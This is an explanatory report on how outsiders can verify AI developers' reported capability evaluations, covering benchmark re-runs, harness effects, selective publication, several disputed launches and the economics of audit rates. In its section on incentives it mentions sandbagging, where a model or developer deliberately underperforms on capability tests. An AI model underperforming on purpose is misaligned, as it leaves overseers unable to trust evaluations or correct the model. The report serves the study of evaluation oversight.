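# Verifying AI developers' reported capability evaluations through audits and monitoring

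## What do AI developers report about their models, and what does checking it mean?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish the scores. One kind of test, a capability evaluation, measures what a model can do, such as answer physics questions or break into computer systems, by having it attempt a fixed set of tasks under set conditions. Buyers choose products partly on these scores, and developers commit in their own safety plans to actions that depend on them. Yet hardly anyone outside the company sees how a score was produced. Verification means finding out whether a reported score is true. Because this costs money, someone has to decide which developers to check and how often.

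### One evaluation, from question to score

GPQA Diamond is a useful example because it is short and many developers report it. It consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, includes a question about two quantum states that last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. It asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. The shorter-lived state has an energy spread of somewhat under a millionth of an electronvolt, so only the largest option, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, is large enough. The testing software sends the model each question with an instruction to reply with the word "ANSWER" and a letter, then extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of correct answers.

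Random guessing would score 25%. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, experts with a PhD score 65%, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. In Inspect Evals' own runs from December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9%. Each of these scores has a standard error, which is roughly how much the score would typically vary if the test used a different 198 questions of the same kind. For a score near 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 198), or 3.4 percentage points.

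The harness is the software, prompts, tools and computing budget used to test a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks (standard, shared tests) independently of the developers, compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond. The programs used different prompts, and their default temperatures, which set how much randomness goes into the answers, ranged from 0 to 1. These choices matter little on this test. When Epoch varied them for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so few questions. The harness matters much more on agentic tests, where the model works through many steps with tools. Changing only the scaffold, the part of the harness that operates the agent and supplies its tools, moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi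 K2 Thinking.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that it matters for safety because testers who fail to elicit a model's full abilities get a false negative, wrongly concluding that the model cannot do something. A score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the amount of elicitation effort, and a report that gives only the model's name and a percentage omits most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

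### Where the scores appear, and who acts on them

A developer's report is any published or filed statement of how a model performed on a capability evaluation. Launch posts are the most visible kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games without instructions) and 100% on ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into working attacks). A system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, should explain how the tests were run and usually also covers dangerous capabilities. Where a law requires it, the developer also files a report with a regulator, which the public may never see.

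Forlini (2026) observes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that a good position on the leaderboards helps a company win customers and recruit engineers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that policymakers, investors and insurers also need a reliable way to check what developers promise about their safeguards.

All of these people know less than the developer, which chooses the model version to test, the harness, the number of attempts and the results to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that public material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey of governance mechanisms, reaches the same conclusion from the technical side, finding that the integrity of an evaluation report "rests on the developer's own reporting".

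*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) shows how thin disclosure can be. In 87% of the 23 model releases it covers, from 2024 to 2026, the developer gave no analysis of contamination, meaning the leak of test questions into the model's training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares successive releases within the same model families and finds that disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fell more often than it rose. Its sample was selected, so this is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it suggests that outsiders can't count on disclosure improving by itself.

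For dangerous capabilities, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that practice varied considerably between developers, and that many reports gave only basic information about elicitation, too little for a reader to judge whether a score was close to the model's true ability.

### Four ways a report can mislead

The launch of OpenAI's Astra shows how hard it is to tell an innocent discrepancy from one that suits the developer. Forlini compared archived snapshots of OpenAI's post and found figures that changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of a competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI replied that most evaluation results vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes to give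 its best estimate. Some changes favoured a competitor, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test. An outsider who has only the snapshots can't tell which changes were corrections.

Honest errors are common because these tests are hard to run correctly. Epoch AI measured three models that scored below the guessing rate on GPQA Diamond, one of them at 15%, only because they did not write their answers in the required format. A developer can make a similar mistake when testing its own model and report a score that is too high or too low.

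A report can be accurate and still rely on favourable settings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which ARC Prize, the benchmark's owner, uses to compare companies. The model was the same in both runs, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains. ARC Prize will publish both results side by side from now on, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's post includes a disclaimer that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Whether the higher score misleads customers depends on whether they will run the model with the special harness.

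In selective publication, a developer publishes some true scores and withholds others. According to *GardenBench* (2026), model providers often do this. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation* found no multilingual test in 35% of the releases it covered, and a reader of such a release can't tell whether the company never ran one or disliked the result. A developer can also run the same test several times and publish only the best score. If the runs scatter around their average with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will on average be about three points too high, even though the developer really obtained that score. Developers can also withhold facts about the test itself. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which earlier models had managed less than 2%. Soon afterwards, in January 2025, Fortune (2025)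 reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had apparently told Epoch AI, which curated it, not to disclose the funding until the day of the announcement.

A false statement describes something that did not happen, such as a score that no run produced or one model's score under another model's name. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by publishing results from an internal version instead of the released one. According to Forlini, Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that it had "fudged" the results. Disclosure separates false statements from favourable settings. If the report names the internal version, the score is flattering but not false.

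The simplest audit is for an outside party to re-run the test and compare scores. A gap larger than chance would explain can expose an honest error or a false number, but it doesn't show which, and it may not even mean the developer was wrong. In 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch attributed the gap to settings but could not trace it further because those who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or temperature they used. The auditor's setup can also be at fault. Minimax, another developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on one agentic test between its own software interface and the standard one, so an auditor who used the standard interface would have wrongly accused it.

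An auditor can detect favourable settings only by also running a harness of its own choosing, because the developer's harness will reproduce the flattering score. Detecting selective publication requires access to the records of unpublished runs, since the published scores show no sign of it. Re-running an evaluation doesn't correct for contamination, because the model has still seen the questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy on the law questions of a well-known exam-style benchmark fell by 19.8 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly. OpenAI acknowledged a related concern about Astra's results on cyberattack benchmarks, since the model may have already been exposed to the historical software flaws.

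### Why a developer might report too much, or too little

Developers have a commercial incentive to overstate their models' capabilities, because high scores appeal to customers, recruits and investors. Forlini mentions that OpenAI may go public in 2027.

Developers have a reason to understate a model's capabilities when a high score would bring obligations. Barnett and Thiergart describe the procedure in the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company works out how a model could cause serious harm, designs tasks that stand in for that harm, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the plan calls for an action such as withholding the release or stopping training until the company has resolved the risk. Barnett and Thiergart expect that regulators may also ask developers to argue that a system is safe because it lacks certain capabilities. In both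 cases a low score benefits the developer, and it is easy to produce. Overstating a capability takes work or a lie, but a developer can understate one by stopping its attempts early and reporting the low score the model really got.

Researchers usually discuss deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, as something a model might do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says developers might do it too, and warns that it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full capability of sufficiently advanced systems.

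A developer can have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate the same capability. OpenAI advertised Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. It also declared that Astra had crossed the "Critical" cyber threshold of its own safety framework, and then restricted the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. A less scrupulous company in that position would want to exaggerate the skill in its launch post but understate it in its filing, and an auditor who looked only for inflated scores would miss the understatement.

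### Checking a claim and measuring a model

The proposal to make AI developers' statements checkable predates current models. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that AI companies had adopted non-binding ethics principles and that outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. They asked for "verifiable claims", which they defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. For example, "This version scored 85% on GPQA Diamond, with this prompt, averaged over 16 runs" qualifies, while "Our model is excellent at science" hardly does. One of their ten recommendations was third-party auditing as an alternative to self-assessment by companies. They acknowledged in a footnote that some important claims cannot be verified.

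By 2026, Brundage and a largely different group of colleagues had defined these terms more precisely in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation measures the properties of a model or a company. Doing one doesn't always accomplish the other. An institute that gives a model a new test learns something about the model, but possibly nothing about whether the developer's report was honest. An auditor can also confirm that a reported score is accurate when the test itself measures nothing useful.

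An audit in the narrow sense is a costly check of one report. The evaluator, who receives the reports and may check them, can be a regulator, a government institute, a benchmark's owner or a hired auditor. Audits differ in depth. The evaluator can re-run the test from outside, or send inspectors to watch the developer run it, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* counts as an improvement on self-reports. It can also ask for the records. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, lets a third party attest to details that would be dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and think only the highest can rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, so even a thorough audit can currently miss a false report.

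Buyers and regulators can use an audit before a decision to judge whether to rely on the developer's report. Monitoring after release gathers evidence from the model in use. It is needed even if the first audit was sound, because developers keep changing models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Checking reported scores costs money. Epoch calls reproducing known scores through outside suppliers of computing "laborious and costly". Testers usually average 8 to 32 runs of GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 short questions, but Epoch did four runs for one comparison of suppliers to save money. It leaves some larger benchmarks to others because running them would be prohibitively expensive. It cannot test models that a company uses only internally. Costs rise with the level of assurance, and Brundage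 and colleagues expect automation to lower them but not remove them. An evaluator therefore has to leave some reports unchecked, and developers will have that in mind when they write them.

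## How far do reported scores differ from what outsiders measure?

An evaluator who can check only some reports will want to know how many are likely to be wrong, but nobody has re-run the evaluations from a random sample of developers' reports. The available evidence consists of one small comparison on a single test, some larger collections that mix results from different set-ups, and a few public disputes. In the small comparison, developers' scores nearly matched an outsider's, but some of the disputes involve gaps of 15 to 37 percentage points.

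### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for eight models, the best it had tested from each of eight developers. The models came out between 2023 and 2025. Most of the published scores came from the developers' papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had reported no GPQA result for Mistral Large, so Epoch used a third-party evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

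| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
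| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch tested each gap separately with a one-sample z-test, which divides the gap by Epoch's standard error. For GPT-5 that gives 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time. Epoch set its significance threshold at 5%, which requires a ratio of about 2. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large had the largest ratios, at 1, and Mistral's published score was lower than Epoch's. Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

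With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer could overstate its score by nearly four points, and for some models by six, without the gap being statistically significant. Pooling the models gives a more precise estimate. Without Mistral, which didn't report its own score, the remaining seven gaps average 1.1 points in the developer's favour, and six of the seven are positive. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is √(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7, or about 1.0 point, so the true average gap could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.9 to 3.1 points. These developers probably weren't overstating their scores by five points on average, but they could have been overstating them by two, or not at all. An average excess of one point wouldn't show dishonesty, because a developer knows which settings suit its model. Epoch AI notes, for instance,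 that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its own newer interface.

The sample may also make the industry look better than it is. Epoch included only one model per company, which left out the ten-point gap it had once found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPQA Diamond is also short and public, so a developer who inflated its score would expect somebody to notice.

Government testers matched developers' scores again in 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported for its V4 Pro model. CAISI also reproduced the scores of another Chinese developer, Z.ai, on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). These matches are only limited evidence of honesty, because CAISI ran the tests to check that it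 had configured the models correctly, and an evaluator that gets a low score in such a check will suspect its own set-up and keep adjusting it. On other mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

Accurate scores can still give a misleading overall picture. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own suite it performed like a model released eight months earlier. It trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by one point on GPQA Diamond (90% against 91%) but by 16 points on PortBench (44% against 60%), a private programming test that CAISI built. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it at 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

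CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. However, it is an American agency grading Chinese competitors. The pattern fits selective publication by DeepSeek, but it also fits contamination, since a developer can accidentally train on public questions but not on private ones.

### Larger collections, larger disagreements

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

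This is compatible with Epoch's result, because Epoch ran one simple test in one way, while Reuel and colleagues gathered scores that different people had obtained in different ways. A count of disagreements also doesn't show whether the developers' scores were higher. That is hard to find out because 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

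Scores can differ this much even when the model's answers are identical. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test with 50 questions in which the model must name the group behind an attack. The test's software can mark answers in two ways, giving Meta's Llama 3.3 a score of 44% when only exact matches counted and 70% when a related group also earned credit. The test's creators hadn't said which score was official. On another test, Google's Gemma 4 scored 100% because the software could read only two of its answers and ignored the rest. It scored 70.9% with standardised prompts and scoring.

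### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, The Decoder reported. Epoch, which runs the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April and got about 10%, according to Dataconomy (2025). Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, scored higher than o3 in the same tests.

The December and April tests differed in nearly every respect, including the model. ARC Prize, which had tested a preview of o3 in December, called the public o3 "a different model", according to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana. ARC Prize added that every released version used less computing power than the preview. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ. ARC Prize's later tests support this account.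 The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model also did much worse than the preview on reasoning puzzles in those tests.

Epoch's April test also used a different set of problems, with 290 compared with 180 in an earlier version of the benchmark. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said at the launch that o3 needed aggressive "test-time compute" to pass 25%, meaning far more computation than usual on each answer. OpenAI's launch chart had a second, shorter bar for o3 at about 7%, and the company did not explain the difference between the two bars.

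There is good evidence that OpenAI tested a different and more expensive system from the o3 it began selling in April. The model it sold was weaker, though it had the same name. There is no evidence that OpenAI invented the 25% score it reported in December. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed to the gap in scores.

The gap for o3-mini was wider. OpenAI claimed 32% on FrontierMath, and Epoch measured 11%. OpenAI published its figure when it released o3-mini, so it is less likely to have tested an unreleased version. The most likely cause is that OpenAI and Epoch each used their own harness, but this is an inference.

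OpenAI's relationship with the FrontierMath benchmark drew a separate complaint. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch was still finalising that set when it wrote the explanation, after the o3 announcement. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch conceded that it should have told them more.

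OpenAI therefore had access to the solutions and could have trained o3 on them, but it is only suspected of doing so. A re-run on the same 300 problems couldn't settle the question, which is why the 50 withheld solutions matter. Under the contract, Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but it can't share the problems with anyone without OpenAI's written permission, so a second auditor would need the consent of the company under audit.

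### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies enter many versions of a model anonymously and publish only the score they preferred. In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions in the main ranking and another 16 in the ranking for models that handle images.

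Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the leaderboard to see how much a company can gain by picking the best of several noisy scores. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. These are single comparisons with margins of error of around 20 points either way, so they show that luck can move a model several places but don't give a reliable average gain. The paper's simulations don't give a reliable figure either, because the reported gain is about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

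Singh and colleagues could not see the final scores of the private Meta versions they counted, so how much Meta gained remains unknown. Accounts conflict on how Meta responded to the more serious allegation, that it promoted results from an unreleased version. Forlini writes that Meta denied it, while Dataconomy reported at the time that Meta had admitted it. LeCun's later remark about "fudged" results supports the allegation, but he gave little detail. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch's score for the released Llama 4 Maverick was within three points of Meta's, so an evaluator who re-ran only that test would have found nothing wrong with the launch.

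### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 isolate the effect of the harness better than any earlier case, because one outside evaluator ran the same model with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the special harness, which also condenses long sessions, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level, including "none". The best run with this harness was also cheaper, at about $18,800 against $26,100.

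OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, though limited. In a footnote to its launch post, OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web adds that any developer can use the same features. The 99.9% score may therefore be closer to what a well-informed customer would get.

The comparison with other models was more misleading than the score itself. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web pointed this out after repeating OpenAI's comparison in its own launch coverage. The table also listed Anthropic's Opus 5 at 30.2%, although Opus 5 has since cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

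OpenAI also seems to have chosen the best of several results. Forlini saw a draft of the announcement that gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the same score ARC Prize obtained at maximum effort with the more favourable harness. The published 99.9% matches ARC Prize's result at a lower effort setting. This choice added 1.3 points and is consistent with OpenAI's disclaimer that it reports the maximum score at any effort setting.

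### Scores for competitors' models

Developers also publish scores for models they didn't build. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers re-ran the competing models under one set-up in only eight of the reports, and copied competitors' scores from elsewhere in 22. Language models classified the reports for this study, so the counts may contain some errors.

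Copying a competitor's score doesn't always hurt the competitor. According to *Rufus-Air* (2026), NVIDIA reported a score of 58.29 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the Multi-challenge benchmark, while the benchmark owner's leaderboard listed 45.34. NVIDIA would have used the lower score if it had wanted to make a rival look weak.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra compares models using scores produced in different ways. On a health benchmark, OpenAI tested Anthropic's models itself and used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. On a design benchmark, it used scores that reflected three modifications described by Anthropic, but on a computer-use benchmark it rejected Anthropic's modified tasks and grading and used the official settings. Each choice may have a good reason, and OpenAI disclosed them all in footnotes, but a reader comparing the columns would be unlikely to guess that the methods differed.

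The few independent results agree with OpenAI's figures for its competitors. OpenAI listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and its own Astra at 61.2 on Artificial Analysis' general index, which matches the independent ranking that The Next Web reported. But OpenAI left Fable 5.1's entry blank for Artificial Analysis' coding index, on which The Next Web reported a score of 70, three points above Astra. The result may simply not have been ready when OpenAI compiled the table.

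### Why these checks say little about safety tests

The most common problem in these cases is favourable settings. For o3 and Astra, and probably for o3-mini, the developer reported a real result from a model, harness or computing budget that many readers wouldn't have assumed. The second most common is selective publication, and the best-documented example is Meta's private versions. Only the Llama 4 case comes close to a false statement. This ranking partly reflects what outsiders can detect. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions only because Meta had tested them on somebody else's website.

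Outsiders could investigate these cases because they had access to the test and to some version of the model. They often have neither for a company's internal tests. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card contained "barely any details" about OpenAI's hallucination test, not even the number of questions, so readers could not tell which of OpenAI's changing figures was right.

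OpenAI's internal cyberattack test, based on 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser, raises the same difficulty. Astra scored 39%. For the older Sol, OpenAI published 5.5%, then 11.5%, then 5.5% again. It told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. But OpenAI says in a footnote that the lower figure is an artifact of a 300-turn limit that customers using maximum effort would not face. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's lower figure and between three and four times its higher one. Ordinary customers can't check the comparison, because the public version of Astra refuses to write working exploits.

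Accurate scores on public benchmarks are also poor evidence that a developer reports other results honestly. A company that expects outsiders to re-run GPQA Diamond has a reason to report its score correctly, but that reason doesn't apply to tests nobody else can repeat. In a safety filing, a developer may prefer a low score, and if its harness understates the model's capability, an evaluator who uses the same harness would reproduce the understatement. Some developers also publish no results in areas that outsiders test. Z.ai reported none for GLM-5.2 on cyberattack capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI could measure the model in those areas but had no claim to verify.

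## How often must an evaluator audit before honest reporting pays?

An evaluator that can't check every report needs to know how often it must check to keep lying from being worthwhile. Economists answered a version of this question decades ago for loans, insurance claims and taxes. In their models, called costly state verification, one party knows a fact and reports it, and the other must pay to verify it.

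An AI developer reports a score for its model's capability, which can earn it sales or permission to release the model. If audits never miss a lie, the evaluator must audit with probability at least G/(G+F) to deter lying, where G is what the developer gains from an undetected lie and F is what it loses if an audit exposes the lie. A developer that stands to gain 1 and lose 3 has no reason to lie once the chance of an audit reaches 25%.

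### A loan whose return only the borrower can see

In the founding paper, *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend asked why most loans require a fixed repayment when both sides might prefer one that rises and falls with the borrower's fortunes. In his model, the two sides first agree on a contract that lists which returns will lead to a check and how much the borrower will pay for each return. Only the borrower then sees the project's actual return, and the borrower announces whether there will be a check. If there is one, the borrower bears its cost, the lender learns the true return without error, and the borrower pays what the contract prescribes. If there is no check, the borrower can pay any amount the contract allows for an unchecked return, and so pays the smallest.

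This puts two limits on an honest contract. The borrower must owe the same payment for every unchecked return, because a borrower who owed 70 after a very good year and 60 after a good one would report a good year in both cases. And when the contract calls for a check, the payment plus the cost of the check must total less than the unchecked payment, or the borrower would never ask for one. Townsend proves that a contract meeting both conditions leaves the borrower no reason to misreport. He also proves that honest contracts can achieve anything other contracts can.

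Suppose a project returns either 100 or 40, a check costs 5, and the contract asks for 60 without a check. If the return is 100, the borrower pays 60 and keeps 40. If the return is 40, he can't pay 60, so he asks for a check, pays the 5 and hands over the remaining 35. His total payment of 40 is less than 60, so the contract gives him no reason to misreport the return.

The lender could avoid checks by asking for the same small payment every time, but then the borrower would carry all the risk. Checks let the payment fall in a bad year. Townsend shows that the best contract of this kind checks every return below some cut-off and none above it, because a borrower with little money benefits most from a lower payment. He proves this for cases where the cost of a check grows with the relief the borrower receives, and for cases where the cost is fixed and the lender doesn't mind risk. In one of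 his examples, the lender checks every return when checks are free, and stops checking as the cost of a check approaches the value of the relief. The same mathematics describes an insurance policy with a deductible, where small losses go uninsured because they aren't worth verifying.

Gale and Hellwig (1985) found that, in their model of borrowing and lending, the best contract that keeps the borrower honest is standard debt, with a fixed repayment and a costly bankruptcy if the borrower can't make it. Bankruptcy takes the place of an audit, and whenever there is some chance of it, investment is lower than it would be if the lender could see the return for free. Lacker, in *Why Is There Debt?*, explains that because borrowers can hide what they have, a lender can make repayment depend on their resources only to a very limited extent.

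Safety duties could follow the same pattern as debt. A regulator could impose the full duties on every developer by default and audit only those that sought an exemption by claiming their models were too weak to be dangerous. It wouldn't need to audit developers that accepted the duties, because their treatment wouldn't depend on what they reported.

### Random audits

In the loan above, the lender checks every report of 40, which is more than it needs to. Suppose it checks only some of them, using a lottery both sides trust, and takes everything from a borrower who claimed 40 but had 100. An honest borrower with 100 keeps 40. A liar hands over 35 and keeps 65 unless he is checked. If the chance of a check is p, lying yields 65 × (1 − p) on average, which is no better than honesty once p reaches 25/65, or about 38%. The lender can therefore skip roughly three-fifths of its checks. Townsend's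 borrower dislikes risk, so an even lower chance of a check would deter him.

This works whenever a liar who is certain to be checked would be strictly worse off than an honest borrower, because the lender can then make a check slightly less likely without making lying attractive. Townsend wrote that the result "represents a major criticism" of the contracts without lotteries that take up most of his paper. He noted that government agencies already varied the timing of bank audits and that the US tax authority was said to choose some of its audits at random.

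*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) works out the best way to audit at random when there are many possible reports. A collector, such as a tax office, doesn't know how much wealth each person has but can find out at a cost. In an efficient scheme, as reported wealth rises, the payment rises and the chance of an audit falls. The collector never audits the highest report, because nobody gains by falsely claiming to be rich. These properties don't depend on how many people are rich or poor.

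An audit also leaves honest people at least as well off as before, because the collector gives them a rebate. Border and Sobel explain that the collector can raise the payment due without an audit and lower the payment due after one, while keeping the average the same for honest people. A liar pays the higher amount but never gets the lower one, so lying becomes less attractive. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png similarly concluded that when people dislike risk, audits should be random and people whose reports prove true should receive a reward.

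### The deterrence threshold

AI evaluators rarely set payments, so a simpler calculation is more useful to them. Take a developer with a mediocre model that is considering an inflated score. If no audit takes place, it gains G compared with reporting honestly. If an audit takes place, the evaluator discovers the lie, and the developer ends up worse off than an honest one by F, after giving back whatever it gained. With an audit probability of p, the average profit from lying is

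(1 − p) × G − p × F.

The average payoff from a lie is zero or less when p is at least G/(G+F), the deterrence threshold. For the running example, let G = 1 and F = 3, in units of $10 million, which puts the threshold at 25%. If the evaluator audits only 20% of such reports, a lie earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, or $2 million. If it audits 30%, a lie loses $2 million on average.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same inequality in a model of people who claim benefits or credit. One of its examples happens to match these numbers. Half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the higher payment gains 1, but if audited he pays a penalty of 4 and ends up 3 worse off than if he had been honest. Each audit costs the agency 1, and the agency loses a lot when it pays the wrong people.

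Calculating the agency's payoffs from the paper's numbers shows a sharp threshold. While the agency audits fewer than 25% of the higher claims, every applicant who could lie does so, and the agency's average payoff per applicant never rises above 0.25. Just past 25%, nobody lies and the payoff jumps to almost 1.875. It then declines slowly to 1.5 if the agency audits every higher claim. Compared with auditing 26% of the claims, auditing 36% lowers the payoff by only 0.05, while auditing 24% lowers it by more than 1.6. Any real evaluator will be unsure of a developer's G and F, so it should err on the side of too many audits.

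At exactly 25%, an applicant is indifferent between lying and reporting honestly. Das and colleagues cautiously assume that an indifferent applicant will do whatever is worst for the agency, so the agency has to audit slightly more than 25% of reports. In reality, the shift to honesty would be more gradual, because developers differ in what they stand to gain and lose. If the evaluator audits slightly more than 25% of reports and one developer would gain 2 from a lie instead of 1, that developer's threshold is 40%, and it will lie while the others stay honest.

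### What limits on penalties do to the audit rate

The threshold falls as the penalty rises, quickly at first and then slowly. The last column of this table gives the average number of audits if 20 developers file reports that might be false and all face the same chance of an audit.

| Loss if an audit exposes the lie (F), with G = 1 | Lowest audit probability that deters | Audits per 20 reports |
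|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 13.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 25% | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 2 |
| 19 | 5% | 1 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.2 |

If a dishonest developer only has to give up what it gained, F is zero and the evaluator has to audit everyone. In theory, the cheapest policy is an enormous penalty and almost no audits. Townsend noticed this too: if a contract could punish a liar without limit, the lender could make the chance of a check as small as it liked, but not zero. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, prove a related result: with large enough fines, the average number of people who need checking doesn't grow with the size of the group. But they doubt that anyone could enforce fines that large.

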